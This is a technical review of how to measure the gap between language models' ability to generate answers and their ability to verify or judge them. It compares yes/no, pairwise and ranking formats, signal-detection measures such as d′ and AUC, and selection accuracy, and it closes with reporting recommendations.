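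Some evidence suggests that the formats draw on different information. Scores from different formats correlated only weakly, and keeping only answers that passed several filters often helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gain was 5.3 points when filtering by correctness probability, 2.8 by written scores and 7.7 by both. But a combined filter is also stricter, which can increase the gain even if the second format adds no information.

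All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their answers were short. In versions trained to follow instructions, the relative gap no longer rose consistently with model size in two of three model families. The measured gap sizes probably don't apply to current models, but anyone who uses a single format still risks mistaking an effect of that format for a trend.

### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

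JudgeBench appears to offer a more direct comparison, because Tan and colleagues had four models both solve its questions and judge the answers. The last column shows the highest order-averaged accuracy a judge could have with each coding score if it never declares a tie.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, coding | Judging, coding | Highest possible average, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
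| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 63.1% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge answers closely tracks its ability to solve problems. They add that programs seem harder to judge than to write, while errors in maths are easier to spot. On maths, GPT-4o scored 75.0% as a judge and 58.9% as a solver.

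The two scores have different chance levels, so these differences can't be read directly as gaps. A model that guessed would solve about one in ten of the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options, and almost none of the coding problems. As a judge, it could score 25% or 50%, depending on how it guessed.

The two-order rule can also reverse the result. GPT-4o's gap on coding is −14 points as published, but it could be as high as +6 with order-averaged accuracy. For Claude and Gemini, the judge scores below the solver even in the most favourable case, so the conclusion about coding has some support. The evidence is still thin, because there are only 42 coding problems and GPT-4o's 14-point deficit is six problems.

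Keeping only the questions that GPT-4o gets right some of the time also distorts the solving scores. Suppose GPT-4o always solves 50 questions out of 100, never solves 20, and solves the other 30 half the time. Its accuracy is 65% on the full set but 50% on the 30 that are kept. Another model might solve nearly all of those 30 or none, so the same selection could raise or lower its score. In addition, the other three models judged GPT-4o's answers instead of their own.

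Part of the agreement between solving and judging may come from the prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. A judge that solves the question correctly can then choose the answer that matches its own, so its score depends on its ability to solve. A prompt that discouraged solving might give a different result.

The table also probably has Llama's two solving scores the wrong way round. It lists 67.86% on reasoning and 63.27% on maths, but no whole number of correct answers out of the 98 reasoning questions gives 67.86%. Swapping the scores makes both possible. Llama's advantage as a judge on maths then shrinks from 6 points to 2, which is one question.

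For GPT-4o, a better generation figure would be 50%, the accuracy of picking at random from its own correct and incorrect answers. Its gap over all 350 pairs would then be about +7 to +28 points, again assuming no ties.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of baseline. A model writes several answers to a question, then sees them all together and picks the best. Its generation score is the accuracy of one answer drawn at random, and its discrimination score is the accuracy of the answer it picks. Since both scores come from the same answers, they have the same minimum and maximum, and picking at random gives a gap of zero.

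One study tested models from the Llama, Mixtral, Phi and GPT families on maths, factual questions, truthfulness and instruction following. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's picks from its own answers were not significantly better than random picks. The study concludes that language models aren't reliably better at judging between their own answers than at producing them.

That conclusion may be too strong. A test that finds no significant gain doesn't show there is none, especially on the 160 instruction-following questions. The possible gain is also small if most questions have only right answers or only wrong ones.

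Five of the same base models appear in Song and colleagues' GSM8K results. Both studies measure how much accuracy improves when the model selects from its own answers:

| Base model | Pick from all answers together (Jiang and colleagues) | Written yes/no (Song and colleagues) | Tournament (Song and colleagues) | Correctness probability (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
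| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.0 | +5.7 | +4.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.7 | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +3.9 | +2.0 | +4.5 |

Picking from all the answers at once gave the lowest figure in every row. One study's results suggest that these models can barely improve by checking their own maths, while the other's show consistent gains. The studies also differed in the number of answers, the worked examples and the strictness of selection, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each answer separately and found little difference, which suggests that showing the answers together was not the main problem.

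A shared baseline also doesn't prevent failures caused by the reply format. On factual questions from TriviaQA, Llama-2 7B's accuracy was 37.1% when answers were picked at random but 20.2% when the model picked them. A model that couldn't tell which answers were right would have stayed near 37%. Llama-2 7B must either have favoured wrong answers or often failed to name a valid option, which the researchers scored as if it had picked its worst answer.

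### Agreement without an answer key

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measure the gap with a correlation rather than by comparing accuracies. For a range of possible answers to each question, they record how likely the model is to produce the answer and how strongly it prefers "yes" to "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. Both are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of the alternative. The gap is how far the correlation between the two falls short of perfect.

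This reveals disagreements that a test of the model's top answer would miss. Gemma-2-2B was likely to answer yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". For olives, its most likely completion was "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

A constant lean towards "yes" doesn't affect correlation, so the judge's threshold doesn't matter. But correlation measures consistency instead of correctness, and perfect consistency isn't always desirable. A poodle is both a dog and a mammal, so a good judge should accept both answers. When the model writes an answer, however, the two words compete for probability, so "mammal" can be unlikely even though it's correct.

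Training a model to be more consistent can narrow the gap by this definition while making the model worse. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to make yes/no judgments that follow the ranking of answers by how likely the model was to generate them. On questions about categories, such as the poodle example, the correlation between the judgments and the ranking rose from 0.76 to 0.94 for Gemma-2-2B, but the AUC of its yes/no judgments fell from 0.97 to 0.94. On a synonym task, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77 and the AUC barely changed, but the model almost stopped ranking correct answers near the top when generating.

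### Is there a gap for facts?

Two studies disagree about whether models verify facts better than they recall them. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering always added less than 1 point. They argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds little.

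In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to verify each kind of fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar gaps between verification and generation on real facts with only moderate online coverage.

The size and sign of the generation–verification gap on factual questions depend on how it is calculated. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to verify scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones, so its balanced accuracy was 84%.

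| Calculation | Verification | Generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 50% | +34 points |
| Balanced accuracy minus the 50% chance level | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| Rescaled so that guessing is 0% and perfection is 100% | 68% | 50% | +18 points |

Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing with the formula in the middle row. This formula makes verification look unfairly weak, because a perfect judge could score only 50% while a perfect generator could score 100%. Rescaling the scores so that both have the same maximum still leaves a positive gap.

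For a model checking its own answers, they also define a gap equal to the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share of its answers that are right. This measure doesn't correct for guessing. A model that answers 10% of questions correctly and always says its answers are wrong would have a gap of +80 points, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, the gap for the same basketball judgments can be zero. Suppose GPT 5.4 always gives the right score for half the games and always gives the same wrong score for each of the others. Filtering can't improve the answers for any game, because they are either all right or all wrong. If half the answers for every game were right instead, and the model's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, filtering would add 37 points. Models may well repeat the same answer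 more often on factual questions than on maths problems, where a different mistake can occur at each step.

The two studies also phrased the judgment differently. For factual questions, Song and colleagues used only correctness probability, with no reasoning before the verdict, while Davidson and colleagues told their models to reason first. But correctness probability can detect gaps, as it found ones of 2 to 5 points for the same Qwen-2 models on maths. On TriviaQA, where the format was different, the gaps were also small for four of the five base models shared by the two selection studies. Picking from their own answers changed their scores by between −2.3 and +3.2 points, while the fifth model, Llama-2 7B, fell sharply. The wording of the judgment therefore probably explains less of the disagreement than the decision to measure improvement among a model's own answers.

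The source of the wrong answers may matter as much as the format. Davidson and colleagues created the wrong candidates themselves, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wrong answers were its own. The Davidson and Song studies also used different kinds of models, with one using base models from 2024 or earlier and the other using newer models trained to follow instructions.

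Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the older study found no gap because its models had seen the facts often enough to both recall and verify them. That could be true of the questions the models answered correctly, but even the best Qwen-2 model got most of its answers wrong. The explanation therefore works only if the models could verify few of the facts they failed to recall.

Format could also matter when a fact is changed after training. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models began to produce the new answer but often still accepted both when checking them separately. A yes/no check counts accepting the old answer as an error. A pairwise comparison would make the model choose between the two, and it might choose correctly every time. The researchers didn't run that comparison, so it is unclear whether the models could no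 longer tell which answer was current or had a threshold low enough to accept both.

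## How can results from different formats be put on a common scale?

Rescaling GPT 5.4's basketball results so that guessing scored 0% and perfection 100% made verification and generation easier to compare. Researchers can apply the same correction to judgment formats:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The correction assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses, so that the corrected score is the share it knows. For a judge with d′ = 1, the formats still disagree afterwards:

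| Format | Accuracy | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check, unbiased threshold | 69.1% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Pairwise comparison | 76.0% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Picking the one right answer out of four | 55.2% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Pairs, right in two independent trials | 57.8% | 25% | 0.44 |

Correcting for chance removes differences in chance level, but yes/no checks and pairwise comparisons already have the same chance level. On a balanced set, the corrected yes/no score is H − F, the height of one point on the ROC curve above the diagonal. The corrected pairwise score is twice the area between the whole curve and the diagonal. The two corrected scores are equal only in special cases, such as when a judge recognises some wrong answers and accepts everything else.

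The chance level also has to be right. Using 50% instead of 25% would lower the score in the last row from 0.44 to 0.16.

### From a pairwise accuracy to d′

Converting each result to d′ takes the format into account, but it relies on the normal model. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, provide a pairwise accuracy to try it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash read a successful and a failed attempt at the same command-line task in one prompt and scored both. When only its most probable scores counted, the successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of cases. The conversion has two steps:

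- d′ = √2 × z(0.731) = 0.87
- yes/no accuracy with an unbiased threshold = Φ(0.87/2) = 66.8%

The prediction changes if the judge doesn't fit the simplest model. Kwok and colleagues report that coarse scores tied on 27% of pairs on this benchmark. The table is based on the assumptions that ties occur when the evidence for the two attempts is close and that the yes/no judge uses the best possible single threshold.

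| Assumption behind the 73.1% | d′ | Predicted yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, no ties, no lean | 0.87 | 67% |
| Evidence for right answers is 1.67 times as spread out | 0.87 (as d_a, defined below) | 69% |
| 27% of pairs tied, each counted as half | 0.96 | 68% |
| 27% of pairs tied and dropped | 0.66 | 63% |
| One-unit lean towards one position, averaged over both orders | 1.11 | 71% |

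One published accuracy is therefore compatible with yes/no accuracies from 63% to 71%, before allowing for a misplaced threshold or sampling error. The tie rate rules out the possibility that ties counted as errors, because the judge would then have had to be right on every untied pair.

The same experiment partly tests the normal model. Kwok and colleagues divided the average difference between the two scores by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are normal, pairwise accuracy should be Φ of this ratio. For scores averaged over 20 possible values, the ratio is 0.799, which predicts 78.8%, close to the reported 77.5%. For the coarse scores, the ratio is 0.775, which predicts 78.1%, five points above the reported 73.1%. Ties could explain the poorer fit. The comparison assumes that the ratios and accuracies come from the same sets of repeated scores.

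### Unequal variances and the reverse conversion

Converting yes/no results to pairwise accuracy requires both the hit rate and the false acceptance rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows why, using verdicts from eight language model judges on answers to MATH-500. It compares one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. The last three rows follow from the rates it reports.

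| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| d′ | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| Implied pairwise accuracy | 85% | 87% |

A reader who knew only the 71% and assumed an unbiased threshold would predict a pairwise accuracy of 78%. Using the two rates instead raises the prediction to 85% or more.

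A higher d′ does not necessarily make a judge more useful. When Iyengar used the verdicts to select answers, moving from one call to nine changed the share of problems solved by only −0.3 to +0.1 points. Most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers, so voting raised the acceptance rate for those answers as well as for right ones.

The conversion also assumes that the evidence is equally spread for right and wrong answers. A researcher can test this by plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that, under the normal model, the slope s of this line is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for right ones. The corresponding sensitivity measure is:

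d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Pairwise accuracy is then Φ(d_a/√2). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) instead prints the formula for d_a with s multiplying z(H), which would be correct only if s were the inverse ratio.

Cacioli measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. His measure of evidence was the probability the models gave their own trivia answers, so judges reading answers they didn't write may have different slopes. The judge in the second row of the earlier table has a slope of 0.6. The ordinary d′ formula would predict a pairwise accuracy of 69% if that judge accepted half of the wrong answers, and 86% if its threshold were strict enough to accept only 2% of them. The judge's true pairwise accuracy is 73.1% in both cases.

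Cacioli also tested whether sensitivity measured from the probabilities of generated answers agrees with sensitivity measured from four-option questions. The two differed by 1.9 units for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.9 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.5 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. The ranking also changed. Mistral was ahead on the first measure and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the second.

This disagreement is evidence against using d′ as a common scale, but the two formats also used different wrong answers. The first used the models' own mistakes, while the second used distractors that Cacioli had selected. In a separate test, the models' answer probabilities hardly separated right answers from the models' own mistakes, with a d_a near 0. When Cacioli replaced those mistakes with randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4. The difference in wrong answers could therefore explain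 the whole disagreement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also got 97.5% of the four-option questions right, and when accuracy is that close to 100%, a small change in it makes a large change in d′.

### Comparing scores within each problem

Calculating AUC separately for each problem requires fewer assumptions. For one problem, AUC is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting half. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages this figure over problems, leaving out those with only right or only wrong answers.

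Pooling answers from different questions can make the AUC misleading. Suppose nine of ten answers to an easy question are right and all ten score 1, while one of ten answers to a hard question is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9, but the AUC within each question is 0.5, because all answers to the same question have the same score and the scores therefore don't help in choosing between them.

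Real scores show the same tendency. Iyengar found that a judge of software fixes had an AUC of 0.79 when scores were pooled across problems and 0.75 within problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested four measures of certainty on five models. Every measure predicted which questions a model would get right better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Within-problem AUC is the closest pointwise counterpart of pairwise accuracy. Both compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, neither needs a threshold, and a shift that affects all the answers to a problem equally cancels out. The two should be equal if the judge has no position bias and gets the same evidence from an answer whether it sees it alone or in a pair. If ties are handled the same way and the number of readings is the same, any difference between them measures the effect of presenting the answers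 together.

The two figures also have to weight questions in the same way. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, pools the pairs from all questions, and reports the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence. With ten answers per question, a question with five right answers contributes 25 pairs, and one with nine right answers contributes 9. Calculating the share for each question and then averaging gives every question equal weight.

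Within-problem AUC requires graded scores, because with yes/no verdicts it is only the balanced accuracy for that problem. It also requires at least one right and one wrong answer to the problem, which can take many samples. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four answers include both kinds only 34% of the time, and sixteen answers do 81% of the time. Some problems may never produce both kinds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of the 128 maths problems that Iyengar used, so a within-problem AUC for its answers would mainly measure how well the judge does on the other 84.

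### Letting every format choose from the same answers

Another approach is to use each format to select one of the same n answers to each problem, then compare how often the selected answer is right. The results are then in the same units and have the same baseline, the accuracy of a random pick. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports this selection accuracy alongside the AUC.

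For yes/no verdicts, Iyengar gives an exact formula when a system picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none:

selection accuracy = (pH / A) × [1 − (1 − A)ⁿ]

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and A = pH + (1 − p)F is the share the judge accepts. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer. As the number of answers grows, the second factor approaches 1, so selection accuracy levels off at pH/A.

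A format that ranks answers by the judge's full evidence keeps improving. The table compares it with the yes/no format for a judge with d′ = 1. It assumes that all problems are equally hard and that the system picks an answer at random, instead of failing, when the yes/no judge rejects them all.

| Share of answers right | Answers per problem | Yes/no verdicts | Ranking by evidence | Difference |
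|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 32.2% | 37.5% | 5.3 points |
| 20% | 16 | 35.9% | 55.6% | 19.7 points |
| 50% | 4 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 6.7 points |
| 50% | 16 | 69.1% | 86.4% | 17.3 points |
| 80% | 4 | 89.4% | 92.9% | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 16 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 6.8 points |

The difference between formats ranges from 3.5 to 19.7 points with the same judge. Dividing by the largest possible gain doesn't remove the dependence on the number of answers, n. When half the answers are right, ranking by evidence achieves 54% of the possible gain with four answers and 73% with sixteen. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also shows theoretically that the result depends on the answers the generator can supply as well as the judge's ROC curve. In V1, GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy programming problems on a single attempt, so no selection method could have added more than 0.7 points.

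Ranking answers by score isn't always more accurate than using accept/reject verdicts, because it depends on which answers get the highest scores. In Iyengar's data, the answer scored highest by Weaver, which combines many imperfect judges, was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% using accept/reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scored answer was correct on about 43%, compared with 46–49% using verdicts from a single judge call.

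The number of calls also matters. On GPQA, using the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised selection accuracy by 1.2 points with four answers, 3.3 with sixteen and 4.8 with sixty-four. Predictions from hit and false acceptance rates pooled over all problems were at least twice as large, at 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, because the pooled rates averaged over differences in problem difficulty that affected the judges' rates. Iyengar's predictions from results for individual problems came within 0.2 points of the real gains.

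Selection accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare formats when the generator, n and the number of calls are fixed. For another system, a researcher would have to measure selection accuracy again or predict it from the results for each problem.

### Measuring one judge in several formats

A practical experiment could use 200 problems with four answers each, two right and two wrong, all written by one model and checked objectively. The judge would assess them in three formats:

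| Format | Calls per problem | Readings of each answer | Reasoning limit per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | 24 | 6 | 2,000 tokens |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 24 | 6 | 2,000 tokens |
| All six pairs, in both orders | 12 | 6 | 4,000 tokens |

Each format then has the same reading and reasoning budget, and the whole experiment takes 12,000 calls. To measure accuracy on individual pairs, the researcher should compare one pairwise judgment with one score for each answer, then average the results over the repeats. Using the average of six scores instead would give the pointwise format an unfair advantage. For selection, every format can use all its calls.

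Measuring how well a verifier selects answers requires a second set of answers, with right and wrong ones in the proportions the generator produced, because using two right and two wrong answers per problem fixes the generator's accuracy at 50%. The second set should include problems for which the generator produced no right answer.

Every format should handle ties the same way, for example by counting each as half. When each pair is shown in both orders, the researcher must also decide whether to combine the verdicts or the probabilities. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) asked 19 models which of two sentences followed standard Ukrainian, and averaged each model's log-probability margin for the correct sentence over both orders. One model had the third-highest accuracy under this rule but chose the same sentence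 in both orders for fewer than one in five pairs.

Babarytskyi and colleagues take such inconsistency as a sign that the accuracy reflects position rather than grammar. But averaging the margins over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, so it can reveal a sensitivity to grammar that the separate verdicts don't show. Reporting accuracy from both the verdicts and the averaged margins would distinguish a model that responds only to position from one that also responds to grammar.

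Since every format uses the same answers, the researcher should estimate the difference between formats directly. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* that estimating the difference directly can be more precise than estimating each accuracy separately and subtracting when two models are compared on the same items. The same reasoning applies to two formats.

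McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, counts the cases that only one format gets right. If pairwise comparison alone is right on 40 pairs and derived preferences alone are right on 20, the test gives p = 0.01. But suppose those 60 pairs come from 15 problems with four pairs each, each pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. If all four pairs from a problem give the same result, there are only 10 independent cases against 5, and p = 0.30.

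Resampling whole problems avoids treating judgments of the same problem as independent. From a set of 200 problems, the researcher draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers and judgments for each. They then recalculate the difference between formats and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

### What to report, and which format to use

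For readers to convert its results, a paper needs to report:

- the number of problems, the answers per problem, the share that are right, the model that wrote them and any filtering
- the hit rate and false acceptance rate for yes/no checks, at each threshold tested
- the within-problem AUC for scores, the share of tied pairs and the weighting of problems
- pairwise accuracy with the right answer first and with it second, and the shares of pairs judged correctly in both orders, one order and neither
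- the treatment of ties and unusable replies, with the number of each
- for selection, n, the accuracy of a random pick and the share of problems with at least one right answer
- the calls and reasoning limit for each answer or pair

Releasing the judgments for each problem would let readers calculate most of these themselves. The intended use determines which figures matter most:

| Use | Format to test | Figures to look at |
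|---|---|---|
| Approving answers one at a time | Yes/no check with the system's own prompt and threshold | Hit rate, false acceptance rate and the expected share of right answers |
| Estimating how often another model is right | Yes/no check on that model's answers | Hit rate and false acceptance rate |
| Choosing between two answers | Pairwise comparison | Accuracy in each order the system will use |
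| Choosing the best of n answers | The planned selection method | Selection accuracy at the planned n and number of calls |
| Comparing how well judges tell right from wrong | Separate scores or pairwise comparison | Within-problem AUC or order-averaged accuracy |

If we know how often a judge accepts right answers (H) and wrong answers (F), we can correct for its leniency when estimating another model's accuracy. If the judge accepts a share A of the model's answers, the true share of right answers is (A − F)/(H − F). The lenient judge that accepted 88.5% and 74.0% of two models' answers had H = 93.3% and F = 69.1%, and the formula recovers the models' true accuracies of 80% and 20%.

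This works only if the rates hold for the model being graded. Iyengar found that the standard tests for one set of programming problems accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted more wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.
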